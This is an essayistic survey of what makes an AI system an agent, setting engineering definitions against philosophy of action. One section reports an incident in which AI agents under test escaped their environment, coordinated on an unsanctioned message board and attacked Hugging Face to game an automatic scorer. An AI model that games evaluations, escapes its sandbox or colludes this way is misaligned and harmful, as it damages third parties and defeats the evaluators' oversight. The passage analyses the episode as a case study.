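# What makes an AI system an agent: behavioural and functional definitions, and what philosophers of action add to them

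## What do engineers and philosophers mean by an agent?

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts. Philosophers mostly use the word for people, and they connect it with intention, reasons and responsibility. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it in the 1970s and apply it to almost any system that takes in information about its surroundings and responds. For a long time the two uses had little to do with each other. Then companies began to sell "AI agents", which are programs built around a language model (a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks). These programs run commands, edit files and work for long stretches without a person choosing each step. Whether they are also agents in the philosophers' sense depends largely on what one thinks the word requires.

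### The textbook definition

The definition that many AI students meet first comes from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a voice for actuators. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets and putting things on a screen. Russell and Norvig call the input at any moment a percept, and the whole history of inputs the percept sequence. An agent's behaviour is then a function from percept sequences to actions. In symbols:

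f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible percept sequences and A the set of actions. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and one line gives its function: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square. The function describes the cleaner from the outside. The agent program is whatever computes the function on the inside, and two very different programs could compute the same one.

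Russell and Norvig bring in goals only when they define a rational agent, which selects, for each percept sequence, the action that it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. The measure scores states of the environment, such as how clean the floor is, and a designer typically chooses it, so Russell and Norvig never need to ask whether the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor. They accept that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after the input "2 + 2 =", but say this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They mean "agent" to be a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. David Poole and Alan Mackworth also apply the term broadly in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, counting worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries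 as agents.

### Raising an arm and an arm going up

Philosophers usually start with people, and with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. If a prankster tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may go up, but the sleeper has not raised it, because the movement happened to them. A theory of action should explain what raising an arm has that this movement lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry also draws a coarser distinction. Fire is active when it burns a log, but it does not act in the sense that ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird do.

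The textbook definition doesn't obviously distinguish the sleeper from the person who waves. The sleeper moves in response to a tickle, and a table of percepts and responses would record the tickle and the movement like any other pair.

The usual way to separate them uses words from everyday psychology. A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way, and it can be wrong. A desire is a pull towards some outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. A goal is the outcome at which behaviour aims. People have goals by wanting things, but a designer can also set a goal for a machine, and much of the argument about AI comes from that difference. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention goes beyond a desire. A man can want clean teeth and know that the dentist is the way to get them,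 yet stay at home because he lacks an intention, the state of being settled on going. On the most widely held view, the causal theory of action, an action is behaviour that states like these cause in the right way.

Philosophers also recognise a much broader sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out that agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, since things constantly bring about changes in one another. Philosophers normally have a narrower sense in mind, the performance of intentional actions. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. A bacterium's agency would be one such form. Engineers have a different difficulty, which is explaining why the calculator should not count as an agent.

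### How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is built around a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Running the program doesn't ordinarily change them. The model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. The context window limits the combined length of the input and output in a single call.

Ordinary software, called the scaffold, surrounds the model. Many engineers call it a harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent, in the engineers' current sense, as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from an environment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the working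 folder, and sends all of this to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the context and calls the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and it stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the tool results are percepts and the tool calls are actions.

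The text provides most of the continuity in this process. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests to the model stateless, so each call has to include the conversation so far. When the conversation gets too long for the context window, the scaffold compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter substitute.

Tasks that outlast a single context require information to be kept outside it, and memory files can do this. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that its model, Claude, can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. The technology outlet VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that without such tools "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's approach was to have an initial agent set up the environment, then have a coding agent make some progress in each session and leave material for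 the next. An instance is one running conversation or task with its own context, and many instances can run on the same weights at once.

It is not always easy to tell how much of the resulting behaviour comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case from 2025 in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. An outside observer might have attributed the steadier work that followed to the model's determination, although it came from ordinary software.

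### Five cases and three families of account

Five cases are useful for testing definitions of an agent. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off, which is about as simple as goal-directed behaviour gets. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, and by doing so it keeps itself alive, which no thermostat does. A single chatbot reply, from a language model with no tools or notes, involves fluent language but hardly any action. The fourth case is a coding agent that a developer asks in the morning to repair a large program. It works for a day over many sessions, running tests, changing files and starting each session from the notes it wrote in the previous one. The last case is an adult human, whom practically every account accepts as an agent.

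Accounts of agency fall roughly into three families. On a behavioural account, a system is an agent if its observable behaviour fits the pattern of pursuing goals, including what it would do in other circumstances. For the coding agent, this means asking whether it would have tried another route to working software if the first had failed. The best-known idea of this sort is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

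On a functional account, an agent's behaviour has to come from inner states that function as beliefs, desires or intentions, whatever those states are made of. For the coding agent, this means finding something in the weights, the context or the notes that functions as a belief that a test is failing and as an intention to fix it.

Stronger accounts require more than goal-directed action, though their defenders disagree about what else is needed. Depending on the account, the coding agent may also have to still be the same thing in the evening, hold to its plan, own its work, keep itself in existence or have a purpose that the developer did not give it.

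The families of definitions overlap. Commitment, for example, is one of the stronger requirements, but it can be defined by what it does. A committed system resists reconsidering its intention, and that intention constrains its later choices. A system made of silicon could in principle do this as well as one made of neurons. A requirement that an agent sustain itself through metabolism is much harder to separate from living matter.

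In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency through seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Together these form what they call a "functional kind", meaning that a system whose architecture combines them can pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change. Each capacity comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has them to a low degree but still has some claim to being an agent, as does a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room. Current AI agents have them to a higher degree, although people still mostly set their goals. This functional account includes planning and autonomy, which a philosopher might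 have reserved for stronger accounts.

### A contested word

Some writers think that engineers now use "agent" too loosely for the word to be worth keeping. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier criticises Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's definition of an agent as a system that initiates a change, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment. Floridi and Sanders accept that a man and an earthquake do not differ under this definition. Van Lier replies that "agent" then adds nothing to "cause" or "force", and that all the explanation has to come from adjectives such as "rational" or "moral".

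Van Lier would restrict the word "agent" to systems that things can be "up to". The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle things. An animal has to eat before too long, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast to chew. Its nature and environment limit its options, and van Lier adds personal history to these limits. An agent's behaviour therefore has what Edmund Husserl called indeterminate determinability. It follows stable patterns, but the agent can always depart from them.

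Van Lier saw arguments for and against a language model fitting this account. The model calculates probabilities for the next word and the system samples from them, so the output follows patterns but isn't fixed. But it is unclear whether a model can choose not to respond, or settle anything without a prompt. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil later proposed a threshold model that defines an agent as a system whose accessible history, adaptive repertoire and external environment always influence its actions and goals. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents.

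The proposal excludes the earthquake but is less helpful with machines. Because the world might be deterministic, van Lier does not claim to know that anything is truly up to animals, only that it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it. But we judge that appearance largely by behaviour, so a definition that van Lier meant to be demanding relies on the kind of evidence that a behavioural account already accepts. Adding randomness would not solve this, since a thermostat with a randomiser in its circuit would have stable patterns and occasionally depart from them, yet nothing would be up to it. Van Lier also argued that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only together with a user who prompted and corrected it. That is a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but it does not fit a program that makes hundreds of tool calls on a single instruction.

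In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) worries that tests of "agents" will measure different things under one name and that lawmakers will borrow whichever definition is available. Two papers at the same AI conference can both be about "agents" when one describes a hierarchy of language models making medical decisions and the other describes systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Companies also use the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a model decide the control flow of an application. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

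Bent's remedy is a set of minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots fail, a standard robot vacuum passes, and a language model with tools is an edge case that depends on how engineers have put it together. A plain thermostat would presumably fail too, because it does not plan, although Poole and Mackworth list thermostats as agents. The requirement for a persistent representation makes it important to specify which system is being judged, since a model's weights alone contain no record of earlier work, but a system that combines them with a scaffold and a folder of notes does. Bent grades systems above the minimum by their "agenticness" and deliberately leaves "agency" to philosophers, so meeting these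 requirements does not establish whether a system has beliefs or intentions.

All these writers use the word "autonomy", but they mean different things by it. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Bent means the ability to operate without constant outside guidance, and van Lier means indeterminate determinability. A coding agent that works unsupervised all day could be highly autonomous in Bent's sense, while it would still be an open question whether it was autonomous in van Lier's.

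On 22 May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium to bring the two vocabularies together. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened it by asking whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". The panels discussed the minimal conditions for artificial agency, whether it requires consciousness, and whether notions such as deliberation and acting for reasons translate into engineering frameworks. Participants generally agreed that current AI systems pursue objectives that others assign them. They reached no consensus on whether a purely functional account of agency could be adequate, or whether agency needs a body. The final panel discussed whether outwardly adequate behaviour can make a system an agent or whether one has to know what goes on inside it, which is the question that divides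 the behavioural family from the others.

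## Is acting as if one had goals enough?

Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour was enough, provided there was plenty of it and it was coherent. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, one uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. People routinely take the intentional stance when they play against a chess computer. They can't follow the electronics and have never read the program, but when they see that its queen is under attack, they expect it to move the queen.

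The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's later formulation that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is by definition an intentional system. The word "usefully" matters because one can take the stance towards anything. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and correctly predict that it will, but we could predict the same thing just from knowing that lecterns are heavy.

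Dennett counted the thermostat as a very simple case. Its "belief" that the room is cold has hardly any content, because nothing in the switch makes its state about heat instead of water. Connected to a float, the same switch could keep a water tank full. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit it, so the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree. Dennett also insisted that the patterns these interpretations pick out are real. Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something if they failed to see that a phone call, an email and a nod would all have placed the same order.

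### Agency without beliefs

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define an agent without requiring beliefs or desires. They start from the definition that van Lier criticised for including earthquakes, and *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) adds three conditions to it. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without directly responding to something outside; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it goes from one state to the next. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of description, the set of features that an observer chooses to record.

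Whether a machine looks adaptable can depend on what the observer records. In 1961 Donald Michie made a machine out of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and contained coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose the machine's move, then added beads of that colour if the machine won and removed some if it lost. An observer who records a single game sees fixed rules. Over a hundred games the rules change, so the machine looks adaptable. But an observer who also records the procedure for adding and removing beads sees a fixed rule again.

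The coding agent has the same ambiguity. Its notes change how it responds in later sessions, so the whole system is adaptable, but its weights stay the same all day.

List reports that Floridi and Sanders think something can be an agent, and even a moral agent, without free will or mental states, and Floridi suggested in 2023 that current AI is a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. This view appeals to anyone who thinks that a chatbot does things but understands nothing. However, the three conditions don't mention goals. A river delta arguably meets them: it exchanges water and silt with the land, it shifts without any particular trigger, and the silt it drops changes how it will flow next. If agents pursue goals, we need a way to distinguish the delta from a system that pursues them.

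### Ten moves on a grid

Suppose a walker stands on a large grid with a goal ten squares to its right. At each step it can move in any of four directions. It moves right ten times and reaches the goal.

A walker that moved at random would do this with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million. A goal-seeker that chooses the correct move nine times in ten would do it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The observation therefore favours goal-seeking over chance by roughly 366,000 to one. But a walker with a fixed habit of moving right nine times in ten, wherever the goal is, would also succeed with probability 0.35. The observation doesn't favour the goal-seeker over the walker with the fixed habit, and a thousand more runs with the goal in the same place would not distinguish them.

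The goal is now ten squares to the left of the start, where the walker can see it. If the creature of habit divides its remaining moves evenly among the other three directions, it goes left one time in thirty.

| Walker | Ten straight moves to a goal on the right | Ten straight moves to a goal on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| Goal-seeking | 0.35 | 0.35 |
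| Habit of moving right | 0.35 | about 1.7 × 10^-15 |

Each step to the left favours goal-seeking over habit by 27 to 1, so two or three steps are usually enough to tell them apart. The distinction depends on how the walker behaves when conditions change.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

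Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. These figures swap if the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. They also swap if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the mouse slips three times in four, because choosing left then usually takes it to the right. An agent would adapt to both changes if it knew about them, but a goal-seeker that hadn't noticed them would carry on as before and seem to be acting out of habit. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could find out through repeated trials. An experimenter who varies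 the ice and the cheese in this way can work out which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at.

This definition excludes the thermostat, because if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by trial and error. The learned policy is frozen after training and generally isn't an agent by itself, although the training process is.

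The implication for the coding agent is less clear. The agent's weights are frozen as well, but if a command stops working as expected, it can read the error message and try another command. Its policy has then changed if we define the policy as a rule that goes from the state of the project to the next command, but not if we define it as a rule that goes from everything in the context to the next command.

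### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices like this one are unavoidable. The paper starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each part of the definition depends on an earlier commitment, and calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

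When a person uses a stick, one can count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables one puts into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues say. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input can look adaptive, because its output varies with the input, or fixed, because its rule stays the same. Goals are the most troublesome part. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem appears in mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer what a system values from what it does. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

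I think this argument shows that the question "is it an agent?" is incomplete until one specifies which system, which variables and which changes are meant. It doesn't show that the answer is a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but there are good reasons to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. That is harder to accept, because the zero reward function is compatible with any behaviour, and attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as one way to choose between frames, which is close to what Dennett meant by "usefully".

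In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) uses a slime mould to show how different fields describe the same behaviour. The mould finds the shortest route through a maze to food, and when researchers cut that route, it finds the second-best one. A control theorist sees feedback, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist might see no agency at all because the mould has no explicit representation of a goal. Hallgren treats these as modelling choices. But the models also make different predictions, such as whether the mould can use what happened in one maze in the next, and experiments can decide between these predictions.

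Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is optimising for something. If there is no cheese in a maze, no path is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that is desperate for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about. The measure gives a score of zero whatever the mouse does, which tells us nothing about what it wants. Adding a second mouse makes the measure harder to compute, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially. They also ask how finely one should describe a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody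 can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The missing cheese seems to me the least worrying of these problems. Some conditions aren't informative, like the grid with the goal always on the right, and the remedy is to test under others. How finely to state a goal is a real problem, but experiments can make progress on it. Julius Adler found in 1969 that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, so it is following the chemical rather than the nourishment. One could always ask a finer question, but that is also true of a woman running for a bus. She may not know herself whether she wants that bus or just wants to be on time, and nobody concludes from this that she is running for no reason.

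### Explanation as evidence

List likes Dennett's method but thinks Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. On List's realist version, successfully explaining a system as an agent is evidence that it is one, but doesn't make it one. Similarly, physicists explain a great deal by assuming gravity, which is a good reason to think that gravity is real.

List uses this approach to argue that AI systems could have free will if they meet three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control, so that those states make the difference to what it does. An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker.

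List argues that even a program running on deterministic hardware can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one next step is possible given the exact state of every circuit, but several are possible given only that the system believes a test is failing and has the goal of making it pass. List thinks that this second level is the one that matters for choice. A sceptic will say that this just leaves out the details that settle the outcome. That may be right, but the objection would apply equally to people if their brains turned out to be deterministic.

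List uses a two-part test for causal control. When a committee member who intends to vote yes raises an arm, the intention makes the difference if, first, the arm would have stayed down without it and, second, the arm would also have gone up in other similar circumstances in which the member had the same intention. The exact pattern of firing neurons fails the first part, because a slightly different pattern would have raised the arm just as well. One could apply both parts to the coding agent by removing the record of a failed test from its context and checking whether it still edits the file, then keeping the record, changing some irrelevant details and checking whether it makes the edit again.

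List doesn't ascribe free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, because one can explain them perfectly well, and perhaps more simply, as mechanisms. The agent explanation has to be clearly superior, and List thinks it may be for a system so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. But feasibility depends on who is explaining, and researchers may get much better at tracing what happens inside a language model. It would be odd if the model lost its free will as a result. On List's view it needn't, because only one piece of evidence would be gone, and the high-level states could still be what makes the difference. The two-part test is therefore more informative than the fact that nobody can yet follow the mechanism.

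### The lookup table and the puppet

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could talk like a person just by looking up its replies. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some length, and the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster.

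Block's argument was about intelligence, but one can build a version for goals. A 21 by 21 grid has 441 squares, so a table with one line for each pair of different positions for the walker and the goal needs 441 × 440 = 194,040 lines. That would fit easily on a phone. The walker looks up the two positions and makes the move listed. It will go straight to the goal wherever the goal is placed, so it passes the test that the creature of habit failed. Those who find it absurd to say that this walker wants anything will conclude that even behaviour under changed conditions isn't enough.

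A common reply is that such tables are impossible to build for anything interesting. The grid table is small because only two positions matter. A table for Russell and Norvig's function from percept sequences to actions needs an entry for every possible history. With ten possible percepts at each of a hundred steps, there are 10^100 full-length histories, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. So any real system that copes with a huge range of new situations must be working out its actions from something more compact. This is a good reason to treat flexible behaviour as evidence of internal structure, but it doesn't save a behavioural definition, because Block's argument only requires the table to be conceivable.

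Kenton and colleagues' point about thermostats suggests another reply, which is that the programmers and the table together are an agent, because the programmers would have written different lines if moves on the grid had worked differently. I find this fairly convincing, but accepting it means conceding a lot to Block. The table by itself behaves perfectly and still isn't an agent, because the programmers did the adapting. A behaviourist can insist that the table is an agent and that we deny this only because we know how it works.

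A smaller, more practical version of this worry applies to language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate over whether the models' success comes from human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching. If a coding agent fixes a bug that appears a thousand times in its training data, it might be doing something close to looking up the answer, so an unfamiliar bug is a better test. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current methods of matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile to settle the issue without behavioural evidence.

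A puppet raises a different problem. If someone moves the cup that a marionette is reaching for, the marionette's hand follows it. The puppet passes the test because the puppeteer does. List's test of control correctly excludes the puppet, because the state that makes the difference is the puppeteer's intention rather than anything inside the puppet. Abel and colleagues could say that a boundary around the puppet and puppeteer together contains an agent, but a boundary around the puppet alone doesn't.

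Some people think that AI systems are more like puppets than they appear. List quotes Sven Nyholm's view that robots don't act independently of people and that we should see their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system waiting for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. Critics have called corporations puppets as well, and Kendy Hess replies that they act from their own "actional springs". The coding agent's developer starts the work, but if a test begins to fail while the developer is away, the agent will still change its edits, whereas a puppet stops moving when its puppeteer leaves. But a thermostat also works with nobody present, so independence from an operator isn't enough to make something an agent.

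### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that may have included impossible problems. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept those answers.

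People immediately argued about how to describe this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "civilizations" and "brave comrades". In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope", and the economist Christian Catalini said the cause was training, not evil intent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was extremely hard to discuss the incident without anthropomorphic language. Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026) reports a disagreement within Google DeepMind, where Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded words like "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned about "insufficient anthropomorphism". Salvaggio, in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), complained that the industry reads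 intentions into everything its models do. Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* argues that we predict AIs better when we treat them as human-like, which is roughly Dennett's argument.

It helps to separate emotional language from talk of goals. One can say that the agents were trying to pass a test without saying that they were brave or enjoyed each other's company. The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends talk of goals because it yields testable counterfactuals.

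A mistake the agents made shows how this could work. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they were "mistakenly concerned" that the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated to get an answer. They got this idea from a paper about the test. Their belief about how the scorer worked, rather than how it actually worked, therefore explains why they went to such lengths to fool it. If that is right, agents that knew the scorer would accept their answers should have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. Water, by contrast, responds to the actual slope and can't be wrong about it. Catalini may well be right that training gave the agents their drive to pass tests, but it takes the false belief to explain why they picked this target.

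There is some evidence that the agents' behaviour varied as this explanation predicts. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, where an agent that wanted to pass would most need help. But this is only a correlation, and the 700 attackers are not independent cases, since they shared a message board and mostly ran on the same model. The investigators also inferred the agents' reasons from the text the models wrote while working, which may leave out some of what caused their behaviour. Some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding the answers to particular tasks, and correcting the mistake about the scorer might not have stopped them.

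Greenblatt's summary covers what the agents did and wrote, but not an experiment that directly tests the explanation. Someone with access to the models could rerun the same tasks in a sealed environment, truthfully tell half of the agents that the scorer doesn't check how they got their answers, and count how many in each half still try to find out how the scorer works. If the two counts were the same, the false belief would not explain the behaviour, and a habit left over from training would be a better guess.

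## What inner states does goal-directed action require?

If OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because of a false belief about the scorer, they must have had some internal state that functioned as that belief and helped cause their actions. Functional accounts are attempts to specify what such states are and how they must produce behaviour. Most of these accounts go back to Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* made the causal theory of action the standard view.

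### Davidson's climber

On Davidson's theory, a person who acts for a reason has a desire, or some other attitude in favour of a kind of action, and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes the switch will do it. The light also happens to warn a prowler outside that someone is home. Davidson held that the man does only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. He lights the room intentionally, because his desire and belief give him a reason to do that, but he doesn't warn the prowler intentionally.

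When Davidson wrote, many philosophers thought that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. He replied that people can have a reason for what they do and still not do it for that reason. A nephew who visits his rich aunt may want both her company and her money, and either desire would make sense of the visit. If he goes only for her company, something must make this true, and Davidson's answer was that only this desire caused him to go.

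Davidson also raised the best-known problem for the theory, in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't drop the other man on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, but he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way was.

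The same thing could happen to software. Suppose a coding agent needs disk space and works out that deleting the old log files would free some. It writes about this at such length in its log that the disk fills up, and the operating system's automatic clean-up deletes the old logs. The agent's states caused the result it was aiming for, but the agent didn't delete the logs.

List's two-part test for causal control doesn't rule out every case like this. If the climber's grip failed reliably whenever he had this desire, the desire would make the difference to whether he let go, in both of List's senses. Later defenders of the causal theory, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, therefore required the details of the movement to depend on what the agent is trying to do. If a clamp had been holding the rope, a climber who meant to drop the other man would have opened it, while the nervous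 climber's hands would have shaken as before.

### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal theory in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He argued that a movement is an action because the person is guiding it while it happens, not because of anything that came before it. A driver coasting downhill may be doing nothing to the car, but she is still guiding it because she is ready to brake or steer if she needs to. The climber isn't guiding his fingers when they slip, whatever caused them to.

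Guidance doesn't require reasons, so Frankfurt could extend it to animals that may have none. A spider walking across a table moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking.

But not all guidance is the agent's. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and some mechanism keeps adjusting them to suit the light, yet the person isn't doing it. Frankfurt needed a difference between guidance by the person and guidance by a mechanism inside the person, which comes close to the thing he was trying to explain. A coding agent raises the same problem when its scaffold automatically retries a failed download. The retrying serves a purpose, but it seems more like the pupil than like the driver. (What makes an action the agent's own is a question for a later section.)

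Frankfurt's driver also differs from the agent in timing, because she can brake at any moment. In a simple loop like the one in Codex, the model can correct its course only between commands. Whether this is intermittent guidance or something less than guidance depends on how long the commands run.

### What a reward teaches

Unlike Davidson and Frankfurt, who started from people, Butlin (2022) starts from machines in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, and asks what separates the simplest agents from things that aren't agents. Butlin draws on a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird enters a certain visual state when there are red pellets in front of it. It pecks, the pellets taste good, and it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske counted the pecking as an action because the bird learned to do it, and learned it partly because the state occurs when red pellets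 are present.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when it was in an internal state that goes with pictures of pandas. It satisfies the conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. On this account, that is because its outputs had no effect on which inputs it received next. For each picture, training supplied the correct label and adjusted the network towards producing it.

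In reinforcement learning, a program instead gets a numerical reward after each action, and its action helps to determine the situation it faces next. Many such programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action they move the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a game offers one point for going left. Going right earns nothing, but it leads to a room where opening a chest earns ten points. At first all the estimates are zero. As the program repeatedly opens the chest, its estimate for doing so approaches 10. With γ at 0.9, its estimate for going right then rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, above the one point for going left. The program now goes right because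 doing so lets it reach the chest. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and it is why reinforcement learners count as minimal agents while AlexNet is only a classifier.

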